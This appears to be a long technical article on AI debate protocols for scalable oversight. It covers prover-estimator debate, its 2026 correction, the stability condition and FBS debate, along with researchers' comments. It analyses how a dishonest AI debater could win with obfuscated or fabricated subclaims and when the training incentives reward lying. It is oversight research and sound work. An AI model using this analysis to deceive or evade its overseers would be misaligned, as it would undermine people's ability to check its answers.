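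In a comment on the 2025 post, Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked whether the mere existence of a small Bob is "too weak to be practically relevant". His doubt seems justified. The theorem rules out one reason the protocol could fail, that every winning Bob would have to be vastly more powerful than Alice, but whether training finds a winning Bob is an empirical question.

Even the "small" Bob can be very large. The corrected version gives his circuit a size of

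O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²),

where n is the length of a question in bits, and each gate in the circuit may be a call to Alice. The number of corrections grows with 2^q, the number of combinations of answers. Each correction has to adjust 2^q probabilities, and writing out the whole distribution contributes another factor of 2^q.

The factor 2^(3q) is 4,096 when q is 4 and about a billion when q is 10. For a literature review that weighed 30 studies in a single split, it would be about 10²⁷. The theorem therefore treats q as a small constant. Alice can sometimes break a wide split into several narrower ones, but this may change the argument. For example, a conclusion can have majority support within most groups of studies but not among all the studies combined.

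The allowance η increases the bound on Bob's size because η must be small compared with honest Alice's payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1). If η is a fixed fraction of that payoff, the factor 1/η² grows as ρ^(2d), while the number of leaves is q^d. In a deep tree, the bound is therefore better than searching every leaf only if ρ² is less than q. This holds for a majority vote over nine subclaims, where ρ² is 3.24, but never for AND, where ρ equals q.

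For the 1,024-leaf tree, which has five levels of four subclaims joined by AND, setting η to 1% of honest Alice's payoff gives a bound of about 70 quadrillion, before multiplying by n and by a constant the theorem does not specify. A person would still judge only one leaf, and the best Bob might be far smaller than the bound. But the theorem does not guarantee that Bob would be small enough to be practical for an argument of this size.

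### A guarantee about averages

The soundness theorem averages over a distribution of questions. On a single question, Alice can be wrong and still come out ahead.

This happens often in the software example. Suppose Alice defends many different changes, each with one broken part, and always says that 75% is too low. Three times out of four, she picks a part that works and earns 0.25 for defending a false claim. The fourth time, she loses 0.75. Her average payoff is zero even though she wins most of the debates, so trainers must reward the debaters with the payoffs themselves rather than count wins. A single favourable result is weak evidence that Alice's answer is right.

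The guarantee also holds only if Bob's estimates match the distribution of questions and the way Alice splits them. If a different kind of question comes up later, such as one about changes whose second part is usually the broken one, Alice may know something that Bob's estimates do not reflect.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought this kind of guarantee was probably the best possible for such a protocol. But Li and colleagues later found a protocol that handles the same class of problems and has a guarantee that covers each question separately.

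### Why Alice must commit first

The soundness theorem shows that for every Alice there is a Bob who limits her payoff, but the proof does not provide one Bob who does this against every Alice. Suppose Alice tends to put her errors in the last of the four subclaims. A good Bob learns to give that subclaim a lower probability. If Alice then switches to the first, his estimates are wrong and he needs new corrections. The construction works only if Alice stays the same while Bob's corrections accumulate.

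Honest Alice does not have this problem. She gives true answers whatever Bob does, so she can commit to her strategy and let him respond. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (here Alice) chooses the best strategy to commit to, knowing that a follower (Bob) will respond as well as possible.

A second theorem combines completeness and soundness. Suppose honest Alice's argument is stable and she knows all the answers in it, with each condition failing on at most a fraction ε of questions. Then in every approximate equilibrium with Alice as leader, she answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions incorrectly. If ε is 1%, she answers more than 95% of them correctly.

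"Approximate" means that neither player could gain more than ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy. In the five-level tree with AND, this limit is about 0.0000024, while the human judgement alone can be worth up to 1. Training would have to bring both debaters extremely close to their best play for the theorem to apply. For the tree of majority votes with a stability of 1.8, the limit is about 0.0003.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against a Bob who has adapted to her. Guan and Hou (2026) tried a simplified version of this with small language models in *When Debate Fails*, but the estimates did not become reliably calibrated.

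If Bob plays well, trainers can estimate how often Alice is right from her average payoff. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, a payoff of 0.014 would mean that she answers at least about 90% of the questions correctly, ignoring η. But her payoff can also be this high because Bob plays poorly, since a dishonest Alice gains whenever she knows something that his estimates miss. An average well above 1/ρ^(d+1) would suggest that this is happening, because a Bob who played well would not let her earn that much.

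In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes called the formalisation a big accomplishment but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Judges could already avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but they would also reject the honest arguments that look the same. Bob can also defeat some of those honest arguments by giving low estimates.

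## Which true arguments would be turned away?

Honest Alice is at risk when Bob can spread a large doubt about her main claim over many subclaims, so that each of his estimates is only slightly wrong. Prover-estimator debate therefore guarantees her reward only if her argument is stable. Researchers disagree about how many worthwhile arguments this requirement excludes. The definition of stability changed in July 2026 to correct an error.

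### Measuring how fragile an argument is

When Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers, he also implies an overall probability for each subclaim, which is the total for all the combinations in which it is true. This is the subclaim's marginal probability. In the corrected paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability by comparing the marginals with the correct answers. A split has stability ρ if, whatever distribution Bob gives,

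error in the parent claim ≤ ρ × largest error in any subclaim.

For the four true subclaims joined by AND, ρ was 4 because Bob could deny the parent claim completely while being only 25 percentage points wrong about each subclaim. With q such subclaims, ρ is q.

Bob usually has to deny more when a claim depends on a majority vote. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if a majority of the papers in a field are correct and support it. If 66 of 99 papers are correct and support it, Bob has to deny at least 17 of them to reverse the majority. If he spreads his denials evenly, he is wrong about each of the 66 with probability 17/66, or about a quarter, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 papers support the claim, he has to deny just one, and ρ is 50.

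| Supporting papers, out of 99 | Papers Bob must deny | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 51 | 2 | 25.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

In a large literature where a fraction f of the papers support the claim, ρ is about f/(f − ½).

The value of ρ depends on the true answers as well as on the aggregator. Suppose a claim is true only if all its subclaims are true. If the claim is false, ρ is 1 however many subclaims there are, because Bob can make the claim look true only by calling every false subclaim true. Arguing that a contract is unsafe because of one bad clause is therefore much easier than arguing that all its clauses are fine.

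A low ρ also doesn't mean there is a lot of evidence. If a claim rests entirely on one clinical trial, ρ is 1, because Bob can't doubt the claim without doubting the trial just as much. Arguments become fragile when Bob can doubt many parts of them slightly.

Stability turns out to equal fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists already used. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, would reverse the parent. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, and make the total as large as possible:

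maximise Σ w_B, where the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1.

Let F be the largest total. Bob can pick a block at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and reverse every answer in it. He then always gets the parent wrong but gets each subclaim wrong with probability at most 1/F, so ρ is at least F.

Bob can do no better than this. Suppose each subclaim gets a score, and the scores in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the scores is also F, because the two calculations are dual linear programs, as *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) notes. Bob gets the parent wrong only when he reverses a whole sensitive block, so the parent's error is at most F times the largest error in a subclaim. In the example with 66 supporting papers, each paper's score is 1/17, so the sum is 66/17.

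Plain block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap, which is three here because only three separate groups of 17 fit into 66 papers. Fractional block sensitivity allows weighted, overlapping groups, which give 3.9.

### Why only honest Alice needs stability

Suppose a contract is safe only if all 20 of its clauses are safe. The trainers have set ρ to 4, with one level of splitting, so the opening reward is 1/16, or 0.0625. Bob says the contract has a 0% chance of being safe and that exactly one clause is unsafe, so he gives each clause a 95% chance of being safe. His figures are consistent, so Alice earns nothing before the human judgement.

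If the contract is safe, honest Alice picks any clause, says 95% is too low, and earns 0.05. Bob would have lost 0.0625 by telling the truth, so he does better by lying, and Alice gets less than the theorem guarantees for stable arguments.

In the second case, one clause really is bad and neither debater knows which. Bob's estimates are now correct, and Alice earns nothing on average if she insists that the contract is safe. Soundness concerns only this case, where Bob is honest and needs estimates that Alice can't beat. He can find them however fragile her argument is. Completeness concerns the first case, where the same estimates are a lie. If Alice's argument is fragile, Bob loses little by lying, so a fragile argument does badly even when it is true.

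The trainers could set ρ to 20, and the guarantee would then cover the safe contract. But the opening reward would fall from 1/16 to 1/400, a much weaker training signal.

Several researchers defend the condition much as the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate defended its limit on sensitivity. Li and colleagues say we should be very suspicious of an argument if every step relies on fuzzy human judgement and changing one piece of evidence could overturn it. Chen and colleagues, who propose supervising AI without a second debater, assume that a result should still hold if a few human answers are wrong. Scientists already test meta-analyses in this way by dropping one study at a time and checking whether the conclusion holds.

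Chen and colleagues' condition is stricter in one respect, because it treats all answers alike. If changing fewer than a fraction ε of the answers cannot alter the result, ρ is at most about 1/ε. When two thirds of papers support the claim, a sixth of all papers must change to reverse the majority, so the bound is 6. The exact value is 4 because only changing papers that support the claim helps Bob.

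This defence works well for fuzzy judgements, but it is much weaker for arguments whose steps are all nearly certain. In a careful mathematical proof, for example, needing every step is not a sign of bad reasoning.

### The 2025 definition and its correction

The June 2025 preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true given particular answers to the earlier ones. If all of Bob's conditional estimates were within ε of the truth, his estimate for the parent claim had to be within ρ × ε, where ρ is less than 1, so errors had to shrink on the way up the tree. In their post, Brown-Cohen and Irving say that if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%.

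The rules had the same problem as the definition. After the random draw, Alice could take one of Bob's conditional estimates into the next round, where the judge compared it with the subclaim's actual truth value. Suppose again that exactly one of four software parts is broken and nobody knows which. If the first three are drawn as working, Bob has to give the fourth a 0% chance of working. But the draw is only a simulation, and the fourth part actually has a 75% chance of working. Alice can say that 0% is too low and earn 0.75 on average, even though Bob's distribution was correct and her main claim was false.

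The corrected rules carry the marginal, which is 75% for every part, into the next round. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the version dated 23 July 2026.

Using marginals makes stability harder to achieve, because marginals that are each only slightly wrong still allow many subclaims to be false at once. For example, the main claim might be decided by a majority vote over nine true subclaims. If every conditional estimate is at most 10 points too low, whatever the earlier answers, the vote comes out false less than 0.1% of the time. If only the marginals have to be within 10 points, Bob can say there is an 18% chance that some five of the nine are false, with every group of five equally likely. Each marginal is then 90%, but the main claim's probability is only 82%. Under the corrected definition, no argument can guarantee that errors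 shrink, and ρ is at least 1 unless the subclaims make no difference.

| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates compared with the truth | Conditional | Marginal |
| Permitted values of ρ | Below 1 | 1 or more |
| True subclaims joined by AND | Excluded, even if there are only two | Allowed, with ρ = q |
| Growth in the reward per round | 8/ε in the main theorem | ρ |
| Exponential factor in the bound on Bob's size | 2^(2q) | 2^(3q) |
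| Stability from independent evidence | A theorem | Removed |

The 2025 definition excluded every argument that joins subclaims with "and". If Bob lowers his estimates for two true subclaims by nearly ε each, the implied chance that both are true falls by nearly 2ε, which is more than the definition allowed. Such arguments now qualify, but the change that admits them makes the guarantee of little use for long ones.

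### Votes over independent evidence

The 2025 preprint gave a way to make fragile arguments stable. It required s independent pieces of evidence for every human judgement in the argument, each almost certain to be right whatever the others showed. Each part of the argument was copied several times, with fresh evidence for every copy, and the copies' answers were put to a vote before going into the next AND. This simplified a method that John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable circuits from unreliable components.

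Every level multiplies the number of copies, so the method needs a lot of evidence. With three levels and 15 copies in each vote, each original judgement needs 15³ = 3,375 independent pieces of evidence.

Rewriting an argument to make it stable also requires someone to know that the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned in the preprint that the protocol does not check this, and that a rewritten argument is only safe to trust if the evidence really is independent. Stability itself matters only for completeness, but obtaining it this way adds a requirement for soundness.

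Putting votes under an "and" no longer helps after the correction, and the 2026 version drops the section and its proof. Suppose four true subclaims must all hold, and each depends on a majority vote over nine pieces of evidence. Each vote has a ρ of 1.8, so the four together give 4 × 1.8 = 7.2, compared with 4 without any votes. Five of nine independent pieces of evidence will hardly ever fail at once, but the rules don't stop Bob from claiming that they do.

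More evidence still helps if it changes the kind of argument Alice makes. If she can replace an argument that needs every subclaim to hold with one that needs only most of them, ρ falls from q to about 2 when all the subclaims are true. How often she can truthfully do that is an open question.

### How much has the protocol solved?

Barnes's comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post came before the correction. She did not think the protocol solved the examples she and Christiano had used to introduce obfuscated arguments, and she called the paper's title "a bit misleading". In her view, the problem had always been one of completeness, and her 2020 post with Christiano supports her account.

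Pfau asked why, in that case, the protocol was not a large update. He suspected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that such arguments threaten only completeness, and so would have learned something important.

Barnes seems right about which arguments the protocol accepts. For claims joined by AND, honest Alice's reward is no better than a random search would give, which is the limit the 2020 post described. But in 2020 a judge had to recognise a suspicious argument to reject it, and Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way to do so. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's estimates screen out such arguments without anyone having to classify them. The theory also now quantifies how robust an argument must be, and arguments that resemble a vote over many subclaims benefit a lot.

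Barnes saw two kinds of hope for the rest. One is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. Her 2020 method for building one was to keep adding subclaims that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. She later thought it plausible that this method fails for many claims, given fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. She also thought the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

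She also hopes for a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Mathematicians can often see quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, so a long proof may be easy for them to check even though every step matters. Nobody has a similar intuition about which range contains a factor of RSA-2048. Prover-estimator debate does not use this difference. Even if Bob would spot a false lemma at once, he can still give each of 20 true lemmas a probability of 95%.

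Irving replied to another reader that an argument must be stable and compact, and that Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims. The last requirement rules out a trick from complexity theory, which replaces a long list of yes-or-no answers with a polynomial that agrees with them. Changing even one answer changes the polynomial's value almost everywhere, so any error leaves plenty of evidence. But each value may depend on the entire list, and Alice could not work it out without doing the whole computation.

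RSA-2048 is a simpler example of the same gap. Suppose Alice correctly claims that the number is not prime and splits the possible factors into ranges. Her argument is stable, with ρ equal to 1, because Bob would have to deny the factors outright to make the number look prime. But she can't say which ranges contain the factors, so she can't use the argument. She can answer every question about the proof that a primality test works, but that proof is less stable.

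Barnes added that stability and compactness trade off against each other, and that the important factor is how quickly exploring the tree gives evidence about who is lying. The reward formula is consistent with this, since honest Alice's reward shrinks with every extra level and with a higher ρ.

### A proof, a trial, a literature and a translation

A mathematical proof is the clearest case of an argument that needs every step. If honest Alice splits a 128-step proof into all its steps at once, ρ is 128 and her reward is 1/16,384. If she instead halves it seven times, ρ is only 2 at each split and her reward is 1/256. That is 64 times as large, but still only half of the 1 in 128 chance that a random check would find a single bad step.

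The corrected paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggests having Alice prove mathematical subclaims in the proof assistant Lean. A computer then checks every step, so the whole proof can be one leaf of the claim tree and its fragility no longer matters. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what Alice claimed in words, which leaves one question to judge instead of 128.

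This works only when the dispute is about whether a proof is correct. Pfau proposed testing debate on a different kind of question, whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. Only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater can present another correct proof that uses unusual techniques, and a proof checker would accept both. To win, the honest debater has to argue about which proof an author would find natural, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that would look like. He meant these questions to stand in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next.

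In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove every element of the offence, but there may be only a few. Suppose there are three, each with five pieces of evidence, and we treat the evidence for each element as a vote. If all the evidence is sound, ρ is 3 for the elements and about 1.7 for each vote. With ρ set to 3 throughout, honest Alice's reward for arguing that the defendant is guilty is 1/27. If the case were instead a chain of 12 necessary circumstantial links, ρ would be 12. To argue correctly that the prosecution has failed, Alice only has to know which element is missing, so ρ is 1.

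A separate question is whether a vote is the right rule for the evidence. Five witnesses who talked to one another may all repeat the same mistaken identification. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. In Li and colleagues' formal model, people must be able to confirm easily that the subclaims would settle the parent claim, and the aggregator may reject a correct split that is too hard to verify. So a true argument can also fail because the judge can't see that its evidence is enough, even if every piece is sound and ρ is low.

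A large scientific literature with a clear majority fits the condition best, although Alice must avoid wide splits to keep the bound on Bob's size low. For example, she could sort 99 papers into nine groups of eleven. If 66 papers support the claim and are spread as evenly as possible, ρ is at most 3.5 at each split, but uneven support can make the argument more fragile.

A wide margin does not protect against a mistake that affects every paper. One reader asked Irving what happens if people always think claims with a negative tone are improbable. Irving called systematic bias a big issue, because it could make the result wrong even if people checked every branch of the tree.

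Barnes gives unsupervised translation, an example she credits to Christiano, as a counterexample to the hope that everything a debater knows has a compact, stable argument. A model can learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without seeing any sentence paired with its translation. Its reason for preferring one translation may be a slight pattern across millions of sentences. If 51% of the evidence favours the right translation, a simple vote has a ρ of about 51, even though a 51% majority across that many sentences could be overwhelming evidence. The argument is not compact either, and a judge who speaks only one of the languages may be unable to assess any of its leaves.

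Barnes thought such cases might be relatively rare. But she expected some of them to defeat even a protocol that could tell when debaters would notice a flaw, because a model may know things for which there is no argument a person could understand.

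## Can a better set of rules accept more arguments?

In October 2026, Li and three colleagues published FBS debate, a new protocol for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate. All four had worked on the corrected version of prover-estimator debate ten weeks earlier. The new protocol is named after fractional block sensitivity, the measure that equals ρ. It still requires honest Alice to have a stable argument, but its guarantee covers every question separately, and Bob's part is much simpler. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules could check the same tree with far fewer queries to the human judge, provided Bob has no other way to learn the answers.

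### The rules

The trainers fix the aggregator, the depth d and a limit ρ. Alice answers the main question, and the debate then repeats three steps at each level of the tree:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each one is true. If the aggregator turns her answers into a different answer from the one she gave for the current claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of the split at her answers. If it is more than ρ, she loses.
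3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation. The debate continues with that subclaim and the answer Alice gave to it.

At the leaf, a person judges the claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's, and otherwise Bob wins.

Bob needs to know only the aggregator and Alice's answers, so an ordinary computer program could play his part. He doesn't look for the error or estimate how likely anything is to be true, and it makes no difference to him whether anyone can factor RSA-2048.

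Because Alice has to answer every subclaim, Bob can measure the sensitivity without knowing which answers are right. Alice could try to make a fragile split look robust, but she would have to tell more lies. Suppose a claim needs the support of a majority of 99 papers, and only 49 support it. If Alice says 50 do, she tells one lie, but the sensitivity is 50 and she loses at step 2 if ρ is 4. If she says 66 do, the split passes, but at least 17 of those 66 answers are false.

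### How Bob finds the weights

Fractional block sensitivity is the solution to a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under constraints that are themselves sums. The first version of the program gives weights to sensitive blocks, the sets of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, would reverse the parent. Bob uses the second version, its dual, which gives a score tᵢ to each subclaim i:

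minimise Σ tᵢ, with every tᵢ ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block B, Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the subclaims in B.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first as packing and the second as hitting. Packing puts as much total weight as possible on the blocks, provided that the blocks containing any one subclaim weigh at most 1 in total. Hitting puts as little total weight as possible on the subclaims, provided that the subclaims in each block weigh at least 1 in total. The largest packing total always equals the smallest hitting total, so Bob's scores add up to the sensitivity he has to check.

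Bob solves the second program and draws subclaim i with probability equal to its score tᵢ divided by the sum of all the scores. Suppose a drug is fit for use if its dose is safe and at least five of nine trials found that it works, and Alice says that all ten subclaims are true. The sensitive blocks are the dose alone, any five trials, and any larger set that contains one of these. The scores with the smallest sum, 2.8, are 1 for the dose and 1/5 for each trial. Bob therefore draws the dose with probability 5/14 and each trial with probability 1/14.

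If the drug is not fit for use, either the dose is unsafe or at least five trials failed. In both cases, Bob draws a false subclaim with probability at least 5/14, or about 36%. If he had given all ten subclaims the same chance, he would have drawn the one about the dose only 10% of the time.

The scores come from older work on checking data with few queries. *Quantum Certificate Complexity* studies how many queries a checker needs to verify a claimed input when the checker may choose them at random. This number is called randomized certificate complexity, and Kulkarni and Tal (2016) note in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* that it equals fractional block sensitivity up to a constant factor. Bob's task is similar because he has to use a random draw to test Alice's list of answers, which is a claimed input.

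The first program is useful when Bob objects that a split is too sensitive. He can prove this by listing sensitive blocks whose weights total more than ρ, and he never needs more than q blocks. For a contract with 20 clauses joined by AND, he lists each clause as a block with weight 1, for a total of 20. The judge can check such a list by running the aggregator, so Bob can't reject a robust split just by asserting that it is too sensitive.

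### Why a false claim leads to a false subclaim

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong and her split passes both checks. Let z be her answers to the subclaims, g the right answers, and B the set of subclaims where z and g differ.

The aggregator turns z into Alice's answer, because she passed the first check, and turns g into the right answer. Those two results differ, so B can't be empty. Reversing her answers in B changes z into g and so reverses the parent, which makes B a sensitive block. Its scores therefore add up to at least 1. The scores of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, because she passed the second check. So

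P(Bob draws a subclaim in B) = (sum of the scores in B) / (sum of all the scores) ≥ 1/ρ.

When Bob draws a subclaim in B, Alice has to defend another wrong answer, and the same argument applies at the next split. After d splits, the chance that she has already lost or is defending a false leaf is at least 1/ρ^d. If she is defending a false leaf, the person judges it and rules against her.

The proof holds regardless of how much computing power Alice has, how she chooses her splits, or whether either debater could find the flaw, so an obfuscated argument gives her no advantage here.

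Honest Alice wins every debate if she knows the answers to all the subclaims she raises and every split has a sensitivity of ρ or less. Her answers always pass the first check, her splits pass the second, and the person agrees with her at any leaf Bob can reach.

### How many debates does it take?

A tree with a width of 99 and a depth of 3 has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If ρ is 4 and Alice's main answer is wrong, she loses each debate with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1/64.

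One debate is therefore very weak evidence, because a lying Alice may win 63 times out of 64. But an honest Alice never loses, so trainers can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she ever loses. The chance that a lie survives n debates is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 191. A person judges 191 leaves instead of nearly a million, and Alice answers 297 subclaims in each debate. In general, catching a lie with 95% probability takes about 3 × ρ^d debates.

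Most of this saving comes from the argument itself. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 subclaims at every split are true, and that each parent needs a majority. If her main claim is false, she has to lie about at least 17 subclaims at the top, 17 under each of those, and 17 leaves under each of those. That makes 4,913 false leaves, about one in 197. A judge who picked leaves at random would need up to 591 of them to find a false one with 95% probability.

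Bob's weights reduce this to 174. He never draws a subclaim that Alice calls false, because lying about those doesn't help her. His chance of catching her is therefore at least (17/66)³, or about 1 in 59. FBS debate is thus a random search with well-chosen weights, which fits Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion that people can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws.

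### Halving gains nothing

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use halving as their example of a split that is available for every problem in the class they study. The width is 2 and the aggregator is AND, so ρ is also 2. For a computation of T steps, the depth is log₂ T, which gives

ρ^d = 2^(log₂ T) = T.

For the ledger with 1,024 transactions, Bob tosses a fair coin at each of ten splits, so he reaches the one bad transaction in one debate out of 1,024 on average. Catching the error with 95% probability takes 3,067 debates. The person could find it with certainty in a third of the time by reading all 1,024 transactions.

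In the original halving debate, ten rounds were enough because Bob knew which half was wrong. FBS debate doesn't use that knowledge, even if he has it. Splitting the ledger differently doesn't change ρ^d. Two levels of 32 subclaims give ρ^d = 32² = 1,024, and so does a single split into 1,024. When every split is an AND over true subclaims, ρ equals q and ρ^d is always the number of leaves.

The false argument about RSA-2048 shows that a low ρ at each split is not enough. If Alice keeps halving the range of possible factors, every split has a ρ of 2, so she passes the second check with a limit of 2. But reaching single numbers takes about 1,000 levels, and Bob's chance of reaching the smaller factor is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Trainers therefore have to limit ρ^d by restricting the depth d as well as the sensitivity ρ.

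### The cost of a wide split

Bob's program has a constraint for every sensitive block, and he could not list them all, because 99 subclaims have about 6 × 10²⁹ subsets. For a majority vote he doesn't have to, because all the subclaims that Alice calls true play the same role and can have the same score. If she calls 66 true, for example, each can have a score of 1/17.

When the subclaims play different roles, Bob can start with a few constraints, solve the program, and look for a sensitive block whose scores add up to less than 1. If he finds one, he adds it as a constraint and solves the program again. In a simple vote, the search is quick because he can sort the scores and add up the lowest 17. But if the aggregator has no special structure, it can be NP-hard to tell whether any sensitive block exists. Bob would have to find out whether any other of the 2^q combinations of answers gives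 a different result.

Aaronson's *Algorithms for Boolean Function Query Properties* gives a method for calculating ordinary block sensitivity from a complete table of a function's outputs. For a function of n answers, the table has N = 2ⁿ entries and the method takes roughly N^2.3 steps, which is about 10 million for ten subclaims and 100 trillion for twenty. Bob's task is different because he needs the fractional version, and only for the answers Alice gave, but a method that relies on a full table will still become impractical as splits get wider.

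There are ways to reduce the computation needed. The trainers choose the aggregator before the debate, so they could allow only votes, ANDs and simple combinations whose scores they know how to calculate. Bob also doesn't need the best possible scores, because the proof works for any scores that give every sensitive block a total of at least 1 and add up to no more than ρ.

FBS debate improves most on prover-estimator debate when Alice splits a claim into many subclaims at once. In the older protocol, the bound on Bob's size has a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 10⁸⁹ for 99 subclaims, so Alice would have to sort the papers into small groups. With FBS debate, she can put all 99 into one majority vote, and Bob can find the weights with a single division.

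### What the guarantees cover

| | Prover-estimator debate | FBS debate |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Estimate the probability of each subclaim | Check the sensitivity and make a weighted draw |
| Who chooses the branch | Alice | Bob, at random |
| Questions covered by soundness | A distribution of questions, on average | Each question separately |
| Honest Alice with a stable argument | Average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) | Wins every debate |
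| Alice with a wrong answer | Earns less on average, if Bob's estimates are good | Loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice as leader | Dominant strategy |

The difference between an average-case and a worst-case guarantee matters most when a single decision is important. In prover-estimator debate, an Alice who defended a faulty software change could come out ahead three times out of four without violating the guarantee, and repeating the debate about the same change might not expose her. In FBS debate, each repetition gives Bob another chance of at least 1/ρ^d to expose her, whatever the question.

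A strategy is dominant if it is best whatever the opponent does. Honesty is dominant for an Alice with a stable argument because she always wins. She doesn't have to commit to her strategy first, and her guarantee doesn't depend on how well Bob has adapted to her. Li and colleagues say that honesty is also dominant for Bob, but this is true only if the random draw is part of the rules. If Bob could choose freely and knew where the error was, he would do better to go straight to it.

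Honesty may not be Alice's best strategy if the only true argument she knows is fragile, because she loses at once if she presents it. If she invents false subclaims that make the argument look robust, she may win most of her debates and lose only when Bob happens to pick a false subclaim. Trainers could reduce this incentive to lie by running many debates on each question and by letting her decline to answer without a penalty.

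The guarantee also assumes that the person judges every leaf correctly. If the person misjudges one leaf in a hundred, an honest Alice has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 debates. Trainers would then have to compare Alice's loss rate with that of an honest Alice, instead of rejecting her answer after one loss. With a ρ^d of 64, an honest Alice would lose 1% of her debates and a lying one at least 2.5%, so telling them apart would take more debates.

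Lechner and colleagues warned that training may not find a winning strategy. They study debaters who face a series of questions and don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept. In one of their examples, opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also found problems where the best learner makes m mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to m × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the label after each guess, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes when k is large.

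### Why different rules would not help much

To prove their lower bound, Li and colleagues combine the judge and an honest Bob into one checker. The checker sees the whole tree, can talk to Alice as much as it likes, and can put up to m leaf questions to the human-judgement oracle, choosing each one in light of the earlier answers. Suppose that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then some other set of leaf answers reverses the main claim, and yet

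|P(accept with the original answers) − P(accept with the other answers)| ≤ m/ρ^d.

When ρ is 4 and the depth is 3, a checker that always accepts a true claim and catches a false one 95% of the time must therefore ask at least 61 questions. FBS debate uses 191. Better rules might reduce the number of questions by up to two thirds, but it would still grow in proportion to ρ^d.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with AND. Suppose all 1,024 leaves are true and the checker asks about 100 of them. The average chance that it asks about a leaf is at most 100/1,024, so it asks about some leaf less than 10% of the time. If that leaf were false instead, the main claim would be false too, but the checker would still get the same answers and reach the same verdict more than 90% of the time.

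For other aggregators, the proof reverses a sensitive block of leaves instead of one leaf. Let F be the fractional block sensitivity of the whole tree. A block drawn at random, in proportion to its weight in the first linear program, contains any given leaf with probability at most 1/F. Averaged over blocks, the probability that the checker's m questions hit the block is therefore at most m/F, so for at least one block, that probability is at most m/F.

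The last step is to show that F is at least ρ^d. At the top split, some sensitive block of subclaims gets at most 1/ρ of the checker's attention. Each subclaim in that block has its own sensitive block, which gets at most 1/ρ of the attention paid to that subclaim. Repeating this for d levels leads to a set of leaves that gets at most 1/ρ^d of the attention. Bob's draw uses the scores from the second program, and the lower bound uses the block weights from the first. The two bounds match because the two programs have the same solution value.

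The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The judge is a black box. The only way to learn what a person would say about a leaf is to ask, and the answer reveals nothing about the other leaves. Real judgements are often related, since someone who accepts one step of a proof will usually accept a similar one.
- Every leaf asks a different question. If all the leaves under an AND ask the same one, a single query settles them all.
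- Bob learns about the leaves only through queries, and each prediction he makes of a human judgement counts as one. This is why doubly-efficient debate does not contradict the bound. It needs only one judgement from a real person, but Bob predicts the judgements for the entire transcript.
- Alice follows the same strategy whether the original leaf answers or the altered ones are correct, so nothing she says gives the difference away.

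Under these assumptions, extra rounds, cross-examination or a different reward formula can't make a fragile tree easy to check. But the bound applies to one particular tree, and Alice may be able to find a more robust argument for the same claim. She could also replace a long chain of steps with a single leaf, as when a computer checks a formal proof.

### Two ways round the bound

Li and colleagues leave open two ways to do better. The first is to use what Bob knows. In practice, he may be able to solve the same problems as Alice, and perhaps also exploit the limits on her computing power. If he can recognise a false lemma in a 128-step proof, he can go straight to it, whereas FBS debate gives him a 1 in 128 chance of finding it. Barnes hoped for a protocol of this kind, though its rules would also need a way to identify arguments like the one about RSA-2048, where Bob would notice nothing.

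Another approach is to stop treating human judgement as a black box. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any question in PSPACE. The standard proof depends on knowing exactly how the computation works. Li and colleagues think it implausible to apply this proof to people, because doing so would essentially mean having to "read the code" behind a person's judgements. Weaker assumptions about human judgement might still be enough.

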